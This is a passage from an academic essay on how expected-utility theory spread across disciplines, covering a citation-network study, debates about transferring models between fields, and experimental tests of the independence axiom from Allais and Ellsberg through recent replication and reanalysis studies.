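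Fame can also create misleading links. Fifty publications cite both John Nash's 1950 article on bargaining and John Pratt's 1964 article on risk aversion, but they wrote at very different stages of the theory's development. The final network therefore excludes links between works published more than five years apart. Nash's and Pratt's articles remain connected only through a chain of three works: a second article by Nash (1953), the textbook *Games and Decisions* by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), and an article by Daniel Ellsberg (1961). The network also excludes the 1944 book itself, since every other work had a link to it. It contains 442 works and 971 links.

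The network has a core of 29 works, each linked to at least seven others in the core. They include works by Kenneth Arrow, Milton Friedman, Herbert Simon and Nash. A separate calculation divided the whole network into 15 clusters of works that have many links to each other and few to works outside the cluster. The largest cluster has 86 works on decision-making in general, and the smallest has four on general equilibrium in economics. Others cover bargaining, coalitions, mathematical finance, psychology, measurement theory and evolutionary biology.

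### Who carried the ideas into new fields?

Doehne and Herfeld gave works one of four roles according to their place in the network. The 1944 book is the innovator. Elaborators, such as a 1964 work by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, developed its ideas without opening a field of their own. They belong to the core but have few links to any one cluster. Specialists, such as Raiffa's 1968 book on decision analysis, applied the ideas to problems within one cluster and have no links to the core. Translators connect the core to a cluster, as two of Nash's papers, from 1950 and 1951, do for the theory of games in which players can't make binding agreements.

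Some clusters had no direct link to the core, so their translator is the work with the strongest indirect connection. William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), which brought the ideas into political science, connects to the core through Luce and Raiffa's textbook. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) connects through the same textbook and through articles by Simon and Pratt. The textbook was the first accessible introduction to game and decision theory, but it is not listed as a translator. The only one listed for its cluster is Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*. Since nearly every cluster on the list has a single translator, the method can easily miss a book that served many fields.

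The psychologist Ward Edwards helped translate expected-utility theory for his field. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he learned about von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book from the statistician Frederick Mosteller. In 1954 he published a long survey of economists' theories of choice in a psychology journal and pointed out where they overlapped with questions psychologists already studied. His readers could take up the theory without working through von Neumann's mathematics.

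### What the citations can't show

The map shows where the 1944 book drew attention, but not whether people accepted expected utility. For example, the translator for the cluster on the foundations of decision theory is Ellsberg's 1961 article, which attacks Savage's axioms, so anyone who cites it alongside the book may be rejecting expected utility. The map also traces the whole book, and several of the clusters grew out of its theory of games, so we can't tell from the map how far the utility theory spread on its own.

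The links come from publications after 1984, so they reflect what recent authors consider worth citing. Lines of research abandoned before then are mostly missing, while Ellsberg's article, which drew little notice for years, is prominent. The cut-off at 1970 probably explains why the cluster on evolutionary biology has five works and no translator on the list. John Maynard Smith's papers on evolutionary game theory, which did most to establish the subject, appeared from 1972 onwards.

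The roles also depend on what counts as a link. Doehne and Herfeld rebuilt the network sixteen times with different time limits and different minimum numbers of joint citations. Of the 29 core works, 24 were in the core in at least thirteen of the sixteen versions. The roles were less stable. On a scale where 1 means identical roles and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement between versions was 0.55 to 0.69 when the time limit varied, but only 0.12 to 0.30 when the minimum number of joint citations varied. Raising that minimum from three to four shrinks the network to 294 works, none of them in evolutionary biology.

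Doehne and Herfeld point out that their results agree remarkably well with histories of the period. However, they chose the thresholds partly to produce a network that made sense in light of those histories, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The core is good evidence about which works mattered to many fields, but the label on any single work needs to be confirmed by someone who has read that work.

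### Three things a field could borrow

A writer who cites the 1944 book could have borrowed any of at least three things from it, and these need different kinds of support. The citation alone doesn't show which of them the writer borrowed.

The simplest part of the theory to borrow is the formula for expected utility, which Cramer was already using in 1728. A manager who scores the possible results of a project from 1 to 10 and averages the scores by probability is using it too, but the theorem supports this only if her scores match her choices between gambles. For example, she would have to find a result with a score of 5 exactly as good as an even chance of a 1 or a 9. People who assign scores rarely check this.

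A field could also borrow the theory's use of gambles to measure utility. This approach reached behavioural decision science through a 1964 article by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who designed a way to get people to state honestly how much a gamble is worth to them. Suppose someone owns a ticket with a 70% chance of £100 and values it at £50. She names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she sells the ticket for the amount of the offer, and otherwise she keeps it. If she asks for £60 and the offer is £55, she keeps a ticket she would rather have sold. If she asks for £40 and the offer is £45, she has to sell for less than the ticket is worth to her. She therefore does best by naming £50.

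This argument applies to each possible offer separately. But the random draw makes the whole procedure a compound lottery, and someone who violates independence may not evaluate it one branch at a time. An experimenter who borrows the method therefore also assumes the independence axiom.

Arrow borrowed only the third thing, the method of justifying a model by axioms. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he asked how a society could rank options based on its members' rankings. He listed conditions that a reasonable procedure should satisfy and proved that no procedure satisfies all of them when there are three or more options. His proof uses no lotteries or numerical utilities, but Doehne and Herfeld note that he cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to justify his approach.

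Nash borrowed both the measurement and the method in his article on bargaining. He assumed that each bargainer has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale, and proved from a few axioms that they should choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains. Suppose one agreement would give Ann a gain of 4 and Bob a gain of 1, while another would give Ann 2 and Bob 4. The products are 4 and 8, so they should choose the second. The theory permits multiplying Ann's scale by ten, which changes the products to 40 and 80 but leaves the choice the same. If we added the gains instead, the totals would change from 5 and 6 to 41 and 24, which would reverse the choice, so the answer would depend on an arbitrary unit.

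### Templates and their assumptions

The term "template" comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019), he separates theoretical templates, which belong to a theory about some subject, from formal templates, which have only a mathematical meaning. Newton's second law is a theoretical template because whatever we insert for the force, such as gravity or the pull of a spring, must be a force. The bell curve is a formal template, so it can describe heights, exam results or measurement errors.

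A good fit to the data is not enough to justify such a use. Suppose a network grows by adding members one at a time, and the chance that a new member connects to an existing one is proportional to the number of connections the existing member already has. Mathematicians can prove that a few members will end up with an enormous number of connections and most with very few, in a pattern called a power law. Citations to scientific articles roughly follow this pattern. But other processes can produce it too, so finding a power law isn't enough to show how the network grew.

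We need to check the construction assumptions, from which the template was derived. In Humphreys's example, the physicist Sidney Redner examined more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*. He found that a paper's chance of a new citation does grow in proportion to the number it already has, at least for papers with no more than a hundred citations. People often describe the World Wide Web with the same model, but nobody has conclusive evidence that the assumption holds there. An analogy between two subjects may suggest trying a template, but in Humphreys's view we have to check the assumptions in the new field to justify using it.

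The construction assumptions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory are its four axioms, and checking them all in a new field is demanding. Borrowers don't always need to check those axioms, because the same template can often be derived from other assumptions. An insurer with 100,000 similar policies can base its premiums on the average claim whatever its preferences between gambles, because its payout per policy will almost certainly be close to that average. This argument assumes that the claims are largely unrelated, so the insurer needs to check whether a single flood could damage half the houses it covers, rather than whether its preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

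This also limits what we can learn about the world from a shared formula. Vito Volterra derived a pair of equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic increased when the First World War reduced fishing. The economist Richard Goodwin later used equations of the same form for cycles in employment and wages, but he built them from economic assumptions, and some quantities that are constant in Volterra's version vary in Goodwin's. Humphreys concludes that scientists can use the same template to represent two subjects without explaining them in the same way.

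### Does meaning travel with the mathematics?

Humphreys holds that all empirical content comes from the mapping, the rules that connect a formal template's symbols to things in the world, and that the template itself has none. He argues that one network diagram can stand for citations between articles and friendships between people at the same time. If the content were in the diagram, the diagram would have to be about both articles and people at once.

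Other philosophers think this leaves something out. A student's final mark may be 30% of her coursework mark plus 70% of her exam mark. This has the form p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂), but her school hasn't borrowed expected-utility theory. Borrowers of the theory also adopt the idea that the weights are chances and that the numbers measure how good the outcomes are. Wybo Houkes and Sjoerd Zwart call this sort of minimal meaning a thin interpretation. They developed the idea by studying how people apply Volterra's equations to the spread of new technologies. The variables no longer stand for fish, but they still stand for populations that grow and affect each other.

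Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers go further with the idea of a model template. Herfeld, in *Model Transfer in Science*, explains that a template combines a mathematical structure with a general idea of what it describes, and comes with suitable methods of calculation. One of their examples is the Ising model, which physicists use to represent a magnet as many small units that each point up or down under the influence of the others. Researchers on the brain and on markets took it up partly because they too were interested in large-scale patterns that arise from many simple interactions. For expected utility, the general idea would be an agent that weighs possible results in pursuit of something. Researchers who have no use for agents may still use the formula, but they have less reason to look for it.

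The two sides are partly answering different questions. Thin interpretations and general ideas help explain why people borrow one formula rather than another, and how we recognise the borrowing. But they don't show that the formula suits its new purpose, so Humphreys's demand still applies there. Herfeld herself doubts that a single concept of template will suit every case. She also points out that researchers' loyalties influence what they borrow. Many analytical sociologists, for example, are committed to treating people as rational choosers, and economists tend to resist models that don't fit their idea of equilibrium.

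Models often need changes before they are useful in a new field. Herfeld and Peruzzi (2026), in *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science*, sketch a taxonomy of these changes to show how varied exchange between specialised fields can be. Seamus Bradley and Karim Thébault draw a simpler distinction, which Herfeld describes in her survey, between model imperialism, where researchers apply the same interpreted model to new problems, and model migration, where they reinterpret it radically and have to justify its simplifying assumptions again. Someone who applies expected utility to governments, for instance, can't rely on evidence that individual people have complete and transitive preferences, because majority voting can produce circular rankings even if every voter's own ranking is transitive.

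### Four questions to ask about a transfer

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, compares transfers of models between fields along four dimensions: the people involved, the formal parts they take, the assumptions about what exists, and the methods. He developed the scheme to describe how game theory moved from economics into biology and back, but it applies equally well to expected utility.

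The people who move a model between fields may be economists who apply their models to another field's problems, members of that field who import a model, as Edwards did, or a team from both. Importers may not need to be experts on what they import. Grüne-Yanoff found that, in biology, the authors who knew most about classical game theory had the least influence on how biologists used it.

People who borrow the theory rarely adopt all of its formal apparatus. Harry Markowitz's theory of investment, which became the basis of a cluster of work on mathematical finance, compares portfolios by the mean of their returns and the variance, which measures how widely the returns are spread. This method agrees with expected utility only in special cases, such as when the utility of a return x is x − bx² for some positive number b. Expected utility is then the mean minus b times the sum of the variance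 and the squared mean, so it depends only on the mean and variance. With most other utility functions, two portfolios can have the same mean and variance but different expected utilities.

Economists usually assume that there are agents with stable preferences who can think about their options. Researchers in another field may keep the formula but replace these agents with something else, which changes the theory's ontology (its assumptions about what exists). The causes at work can then differ even though the mathematics is the same. Grüne-Yanoff (2013) reached this conclusion about an equation that biologists and economists both use to describe how successful strategies spread. He argued that the two fields' models idealise in such different ways that the mechanisms can't share a causal structure.

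Methods and standards do not always move with a model into a new field. Economists and sociologists both use models of social networks but judge them differently, according to a study by Jaakko Kuorikoski and Caterina Marchionni summarised in *Interdisciplinary model exchanges* (2014). Economists want to derive as many phenomena as possible from a few assumptions about behaviour, while sociologists want a model to combine evidence about mechanisms at several levels. In political science, by contrast, Herfeld reports that the arrival of game theory led researchers to reconsider which methods they should accept.

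### Economists in other people's fields

From the 1950s onwards, Gary Becker and other economists applied rational-choice models to discrimination, crime, addiction and marriage, usually without changing the models much. Both critics and supporters call this economics imperialism. It is an example of what *Interdisciplinary model exchanges* calls exportation, in which members of one discipline use their own tools on another discipline's problems.

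The economist Edward Lazear defended the practice in a 2000 article. Grüne-Yanoff observes that Lazear's examples are all of economists working on topics such as law, religion and war, and that Lazear justifies their work largely by arguing that economics has a superior style. Lazear meant that economists build formal, idealised models, derive testable predictions, and work out what would happen if circumstances changed. He conceded that sociologists and anthropologists, who think more broadly, may be better at identifying issues, but he thought they were worse at providing answers.

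Precise models make mistakes easier to find, so a field that lacks them can gain from adopting them. But a rigorous derivation shows only what follows from the assumptions. A model is also less testable than it looks if its users can choose utilities to fit the facts, as Friedman and Savage did with their curve. An economist who explains a crime or a marriage by assuming whatever utilities would have made it worthwhile has not tested the model.

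The philosopher Uskali Mäki does not object to economics imperialism in principle, since explaining more phenomena with fewer theories is a normal aim of science. In a 2009 article, he set three conditions for it. The expansion should show that the phenomena have something real in common, beyond the fact that their descriptions can be derived from the same formulas. It should explain important facts, though people in different fields may disagree about which facts are important. And economists should be modest about their conclusions, because theories about society are so hard to test.

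Mäki's first condition is the most demanding. To satisfy it for burglary and share-buying, for example, an economist would need evidence that burglars and investors weigh chances and consequences in similar ways. Economists who want only an as-if model can reply that successful predictions are enough. That is reasonable if they claim only to predict, but they can't then claim to have discovered why people burgle houses. A successful exchange also doesn't require one discipline to absorb another. *Interdisciplinary model exchanges* reports several cases in which scientists gained a great deal from another field's models while the boundary between the fields stayed the same.

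### Had economists copied physics?

In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued that the founders of modern economics had themselves copied their theory from the nineteenth-century physics of energy. In physics, a body's potential energy depends on its position, and the slope of that energy gives the force on the body. In the economists' version, a shopper's utility depends on her basket of goods, and its slope with respect to each good determines how much she will pay for a little more of it. In 1892, the American economist Irving Fisher published a table that matched particles with individuals, forces with marginal utilities and energy with utility.

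Mirowski's main complaint was that economists had copied physics without understanding it. As a pendulum swings, it loses height and gains speed, but its total energy stays the same. The corresponding law in economics would be that a shopper's utility and her spending always add up to the same total. There is no reason to believe this, and Mirowski argued that economists had never faced up to the problem.

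Fisher's table is good evidence for the historical part of the charge, but the complaint about conservation is less convincing. To use the mathematics of slopes, economists need a quantity that depends only on what is in the basket, not on the order in which the shopper filled it. Such a quantity exists if her ranking of baskets is complete, transitive and continuous, whether or not adding it to some other quantity gives a constant. On Pareto's ordinal view, the sum of utility and spending has no meaning.

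The same criticism and reply apply to Von Neumann and Morgenstern's comparison of utility with heat. The comparison encouraged them to look for a numerical scale, but their proof doesn't rely on it. The more important question is whether people's choices satisfy the axioms, which psychologists and economists have tested for decades.

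## Do people choose as the axioms require?

The first people to use the theory in laboratory experiments wanted to measure utility, and to do that they had to assume most of the axioms. Frederick Mosteller, the Harvard statistician who introduced Ward Edwards to the 1944 book, thought it worth "trying to measure utility in real people to see what would happen". He planned the experiment by letter with Friedman and Savage, ran it in 1949 with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in clinical psychology, and published the results in 1951. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* reconstructs their work and a later Stanford experiment meant to improve on it.

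### Poker dice and nonsense syllables

Mosteller and Nogee gave ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard $1 each per session to gamble with. They showed a player a poker-dice hand, told him the odds of beating it with one roll of five dice, and named a prize. He could refuse the bet or risk 5 cents on it. For each hand, they looked for the prize at which he accepted half the time and treated him as indifferent at that point.

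Suppose a player was indifferent between refusing a bet and taking it, when he had one chance in three of winning 12 cents and would otherwise lose 5 cents. If refusing has a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, then ⅓ × u(12¢) − ⅔ = 0, so 12 cents has a utility of 2. Hands with seven different odds gave seven points on each player's utility curve. The students tended to have concave curves and the guardsmen convex ones. One student chose so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could not find a curve for him.

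They then used the curves to predict whether each player would accept more complicated bets on two hands at once. This tested the axioms, because a player who violates them may need one curve for simple bets and another for complicated ones. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

Edwards saw a problem with the whole method. The calculation uses the true odds, but the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had found in 1948 that people bet as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. If a player treats one chance in three as some other probability, the equation has two unknowns and we can't solve it for the utility. Economists had paid little attention to this finding. Wakker (2025) writes in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* that they attributed Preston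 and Baratta's analysis to a lack of understanding, because they assumed that irrational behaviour was too irregular to model.

In 1954 the Stanford philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to avoid the problem by using only even chances. A coin wouldn't do, because students in the pilot tests often preferred to win on heads. So the researchers made dice with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. The students didn't care which syllable they won on, so they evidently thought the two equally likely.

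If two bets on these dice are equally good, the two payoffs of each bet add up to the same total utility. Davidson, Suppes and Siegel set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1. A loss then has a utility of −3 if an even chance of that loss or a 6-cent win is as good as losing 4 cents for certain, because −3 + 1 equals −1 − 1. For one student, the loss with a utility of −3 was between 10 and 11 cents.

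They could fix such ranges for 15 of their 19 students. Ten had curves that were convex for gains and concave for losses, two had the reverse, and three had nearly straight curves. When they measured ten of the students again, days or weeks later, nine had much the same curve as before.

Both teams concluded that utility was measurable and that expected utility was a reasonable account of how people choose. Friedman and Savage wrote in 1952 that Mosteller and Nogee's results justified "mild optimism". Part of the theory's appeal was that it had made predictions that could have failed, unlike rivals such as Allais's theory. Critics doubted that choices over a few cents were a guide to choices over large sums. A further weakness of the Stanford experiment was that it used only a probability of one half, so it could not detect whether someone greatly overrated a 1% chance.

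### Allais's two choices

The example that Maurice Allais put to the supporters of expected utility in 1952 depends on a 1% chance and a great deal of money. He used French francs, but most later versions are in dollars. People choose first between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
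| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B, because they see no reason to risk a certain million. Many of the same people prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% seem about equally likely and $5 million is much better than $1 million. If someone who prefers A to B maximises expected utility, then

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides gives

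0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0),

and adding 0.89u(0) to both sides gives

0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so this person must prefer C to D. The derivation holds for any u. Friedman and Savage could shape their utility curve to fit people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets, but no curve fits someone who chooses A and D.

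The switch from A to D violates the independence axiom. In both choices, there is an 11% chance that your decision matters, in which case you get either $1 million or a gamble with a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. The other 89% of the time, you get $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option you take. Economists call this switch the common-consequence effect because it comes from changing a consequence that the two options share.

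Allais proposed a second kind of example, and the best-known version comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of the respondents, 80% took the sure 3,000. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000. If u(0) = 0, the first majority preference implies that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), but the second majority preference implies the reverse. The same people answered both questions, so at least 45% of them must have made both choices, contradicting the theory.

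This is the common-ratio effect, since the second pair of gambles divides both chances of winning by four. That is the same as mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, this should not change which option people prefer.

In both examples, people seem to put a special value on certainty. A defender of the axiom can reply, as with the film set in Paris, that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different outcome from winning nothing when you probably would have won nothing either way.

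### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's choices come with known probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961 has probabilities that nobody knows, so it tests Savage's version of the theory instead. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can bet on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
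| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Neuhaus (2022), in *Systematic Irrationality and the Emergence of Behavioral Economics*, recounts that most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. According to Savage, someone who prefers to bet on red must think red more likely than black. If P(red) > P(black), adding P(yellow) to both sides makes red or yellow more likely than black or yellow. The second preference implies the opposite, so no set of probabilities fits both preferences. Under the sure-thing principle, yellow should not affect either choice, because it pays the same for both bets in each pair.

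Both popular bets have known odds, one in three and two in three. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, much as Knight and Keynes would have expected. Savage's theory can't describe this, because an agent who is sure that a coin is fair and an agent who has no idea about it both get a probability of one half for heads.

### Refusing small bets

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin criticised the theory's standard explanation of risk aversion, which attributes it to a concave utility function. His criticism did not use any violation of the independence axiom.

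Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was. Gaining $110 is then worth no more to her than avoiding a $100 loss, so the average dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar of the loss. If her utility function is concave, each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, so the last dollar she could win is also worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar she could lose. These two dollars are $210 apart. Because she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar to her falls to at most 10/11 of what it was each time her wealth rises by $210.

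That is an extremely fast decline. If one more dollar is worth 1 unit to her now, the next $210 is worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The sum of this series is 2,310, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 2,310 units to her. The value of a dollar also rises by at least a tenth with each $210 she loses, so a loss of $1,680, or eight such steps, lowers her utility by at least 2,401 units. She must therefore turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum at all. With a more careful calculation, Rabin brings the loss down to $1,000.

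If the diminishing value of money explained why many people turn down the small bet, those people would also turn down a coin toss that risked $1,000 to win a billion. No sensible person would do that, so diminishing value can't explain the refusal. Samuelson had proved something similar about his colleague's hundred bets, but he concluded that the colleague was confused. Rabin concluded instead that economists had explained the colleague's behavior wrongly.

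His proof needs two assumptions that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't contain. One is that she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, although assuming this only over a limited range leads to conclusions that are nearly as odd. The other is that outcomes are levels of total wealth. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out in 2006 that the axioms don't specify what the outcomes are. If they are gains and losses, her refusals at different levels of wealth are all the same choice, and we can't infer from them how her curve behaves for larger amounts. The theorem still holds, but economists who define outcomes this way can't use one utility function of wealth to explain insurance, investment and small bets together, which was much of the theory's appeal.

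### How far do the violations hold up?

Kahneman and Tversky's findings have held up well when other people repeated the experiments, unlike many famous findings in psychology. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies. The results matched the originals on 94% of the items, though the effects were often smaller.

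That shows that people in many places answer the same questions in the same way, but not that they would violate independence if the numbers were different. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed 81 experiments on the common-consequence effect in 2022 and 143 on the common-ratio effect in 2023. The common-ratio effect looked robust, with 78% of the experiments consistent with it, but they called Allais's original paradox a fragile finding. The paradox tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. It can reverse when the risky option splits its probability evenly between the best and worst prizes.

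Most of these experiments compare the percentage of people who choose the safer option in each of two problems. If people made errors at a fixed rate, errors in the two directions would cancel out, and the percentages would be the same. But errors may be more common when the options are close in value, and then the comparison can mislead.

A woman whose utilities for nothing, 3,000 and 4,000 are 0, 0.85 and 1 would value her options at 0.85 and 0.80 in Kahneman and Tversky's first problem, and at 0.2125 and 0.20 in the second. The gap is only a quarter as large in the second problem, so if she misjudges each option by similar amounts in both, she will make more mistakes there. Under a standard formula for such errors, she could take the safer option 73% of the time in the first problem and 56% in the second. She would seem to show the common-ratio effect even though her underlying preferences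 satisfy every axiom.

To get round this, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked people for two valuations instead: the certain sum they considered as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the sum that, at a 25% chance, they considered as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who maximises expected utility should name the same sum both times, though errors could push either answer up or down. Someone with a real preference for certainty should name a larger sum the second time. The researchers found no systematic difference between the two sums among 900 people online.

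Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that valuations can mislead too. If people misjudge utilities and their utility function is curved, the resulting errors in money don't average out. This is a fair point about the method, but it doesn't explain the result. If the errors in utility are equally large in both questions and people are risk-averse, the second sum should be too high on average. That would look like a common-ratio effect, which the 2024 experiment didn't find.

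Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test, which counts a common-ratio effect only if most people choose the safer option in the first problem and most choose the riskier one in the second. Errors alone would never push the woman in the example below a 50% chance of choosing the option she prefers. By this test, 41% of Blavatskyy and colleagues' 143 experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 experiments, 10% show the effect and 10% show its reverse.

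The stricter test works for one person, but experiments usually pool many people's choices. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the safer option, and pick it 95% of the time in the first problem and 68% of the time in the second, where the gap between the options is smaller. The other 40% love risk and almost always pick the riskier option. The whole group then picks the safer option 57% of the time in the first problem and 41% in the second. The majority choice switches even though everybody maximises expected utility apart from errors.

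This explanation has a limit. Someone who prefers the safer option picks it at least half the time in the second problem, so she can't pick it more than twice as often in the first. Someone who prefers the riskier option picks the safer one less often in the first problem than in the second, because the gap between the options is wider in the first. In Kahneman and Tversky's study, 35% took the safer option in the second problem, so no more than 70% should have taken it in the first, but 80% did. With only 95 respondents, the difference between 70% and 80% could still be due to chance.

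McGranaghan and colleagues allowed for almost any kind of error, provided that people choose what they really prefer at least half the time. Under this assumption, most past experiments are compatible with expected utility. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory, a rival theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly. The lenient standard detected the violation of expected utility in 3 of them, and a stricter test detected it in 9,727.

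Whether an experiment finds a violation also depends on the prizes and probabilities it uses. For one simulated follower of prospect theory, only 383 of 3,645 combinations produced a common-ratio reversal, because in the rest one option was too attractive. Experimenters have mostly chosen numbers they expected to produce the effect, so we can learn little from their success rate about choices in general. But an experimenter who picked numbers at random would often miss a real violation.

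The best evidence on this comes from *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger experiment by the 2024 team. They asked 2,102 people online to value options with 20 different combinations of probabilities. In one set, the options were $27 for certain, a 90% chance of $35, and a mixture with a 90% chance of $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble on $35. Two further options divided the chances in the first two by ten, giving a 10% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35. These five options were enough to test for both of Allais's effects and for a preference for mixtures.

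With probabilities close to the classic ones, people showed both effects. Over much of the rest of the range, they showed a modest common-ratio effect, a strong *reverse* common-consequence effect, and a liking for mixtures. Expected utility rules out a liking for mixtures, since a mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both. The most common combination of the three tendencies accounted for only 15% of individual results, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preference rather than noise. So people do violate independence, but not uniformly, and the direction depends on the numbers. This is a problem for both expected utility and the theories that economists built to explain Allais's examples.

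### Lotteries without the risk

People may find gambles hard to evaluate and fall back on rough methods that produce errors in a consistent direction rather than random ones. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from lotteries and keeping everything else the same.

In Oprea's experiments, 673 subjects put dollar values on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, ten boxes held $25 each and 90 were empty. When the set was a lottery, the subject would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. When it was what Oprea calls a mirror, the subject would receive the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $2.50. Some people might reasonably pay more than $2.50 for the lottery, but nobody has a reason to pay more than that for the mirror.

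People valued the lotteries as they had in earlier research. They paid more than the average payoff for small chances of a gain and less for large ones, and the pattern reversed for losses. Expected utility has trouble explaining this pattern because it appears for prizes of many sizes. A utility curve that is steepest midway between $0 and $25 would produce it for a $25 prize, but one curve can hardly be steepest in the middle of every range.

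Oprea found almost the same pattern for the mirrors, about 97% as strong as for the lotteries. An apparent dislike of losses was about 80% as strong, even though the mirrors used to test it couldn't produce a loss unless people chose very badly. Subjects who misvalued the lotteries most also tended to misvalue the mirrors most, and 75% reported using the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Only 14% showed the pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors. He concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes in evaluating complicated objects.

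The blog Data Colada presented a different explanation in 2025, based on a reanalysis by four researchers. In Oprea's data, 75% of the subjects made at least one error on questions testing whether they understood the task. Among the other 25%, the typical subject valued mirrors at exactly what they paid, and valued lotteries in the usual way. Across the whole study, 21% of subjects gave at least one incoherent set of answers, such as a higher value for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier studies, about 3% did.

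Confusion can produce the pattern by itself. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will name $12.50 on average, which is far too much for ten boxes of $25 and far too little for 90. Some subjects may also have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries.

Oprea replied that the pattern still appears among subjects who made no errors if one uses the mean valuation instead of the median. This is weak evidence, because a person can undervalue a $2.50 mirror by at most $2.50 but overvalue it by up to $22.50, so a few extreme answers are enough to raise the mean. But in a version of the experiment with university students, more training and five times the incentives, the pattern for mirrors was still 82% as strong as for lotteries. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea also denied that he had rejected prospect theory. He thinks it may describe people's behaviour correctly without describing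 their tastes.

The reanalysis makes it doubtful that complexity explains most of the pattern in people who understand what they are choosing. It also supports a point both sides accept, that experimenters have worried too little about measurement error. Allais's examples still count against the axioms. They involve a plain choice between two options, and people who pick at random will choose each option about half the time, which can't produce a large majority for either.

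### Are the violations mistakes?

Savage was one of the people who chose as Allais predicted. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he admitted that he had felt drawn to A and to D, and then explained why he had changed his mind. He imagined carrying out the gambles with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes used above, his table looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
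|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Savage's choice within either pair makes no difference. He therefore needs to think only about tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B to D. He found that he would rather have the sure million than ten chances in eleven of $5 million. He concluded that he really preferred C to D, and that his first reaction had been an error.

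The table makes the structure of the problem obvious, but it also leads the reader to consider each ticket separately, and Allais denied that the tickets can be valued that way. Someone who cares about being certain of a million cares about the whole row, and A is the only row without a zero.

In 1961 Howard Raiffa made a similar case against the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. Suppose you prefer a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. You should then prefer a coin toss between your two preferred bets to a coin toss between the other two. But whatever colour the ball is, exactly one of the two bets in each toss wins, so both tosses give you an even chance. They are equivalent, so it seems absurd to prefer one. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can answer that the coin has removed them, and that preferring each of two bets to its alternative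 doesn't commit her to preferring a coin toss between them unless independence is assumed.

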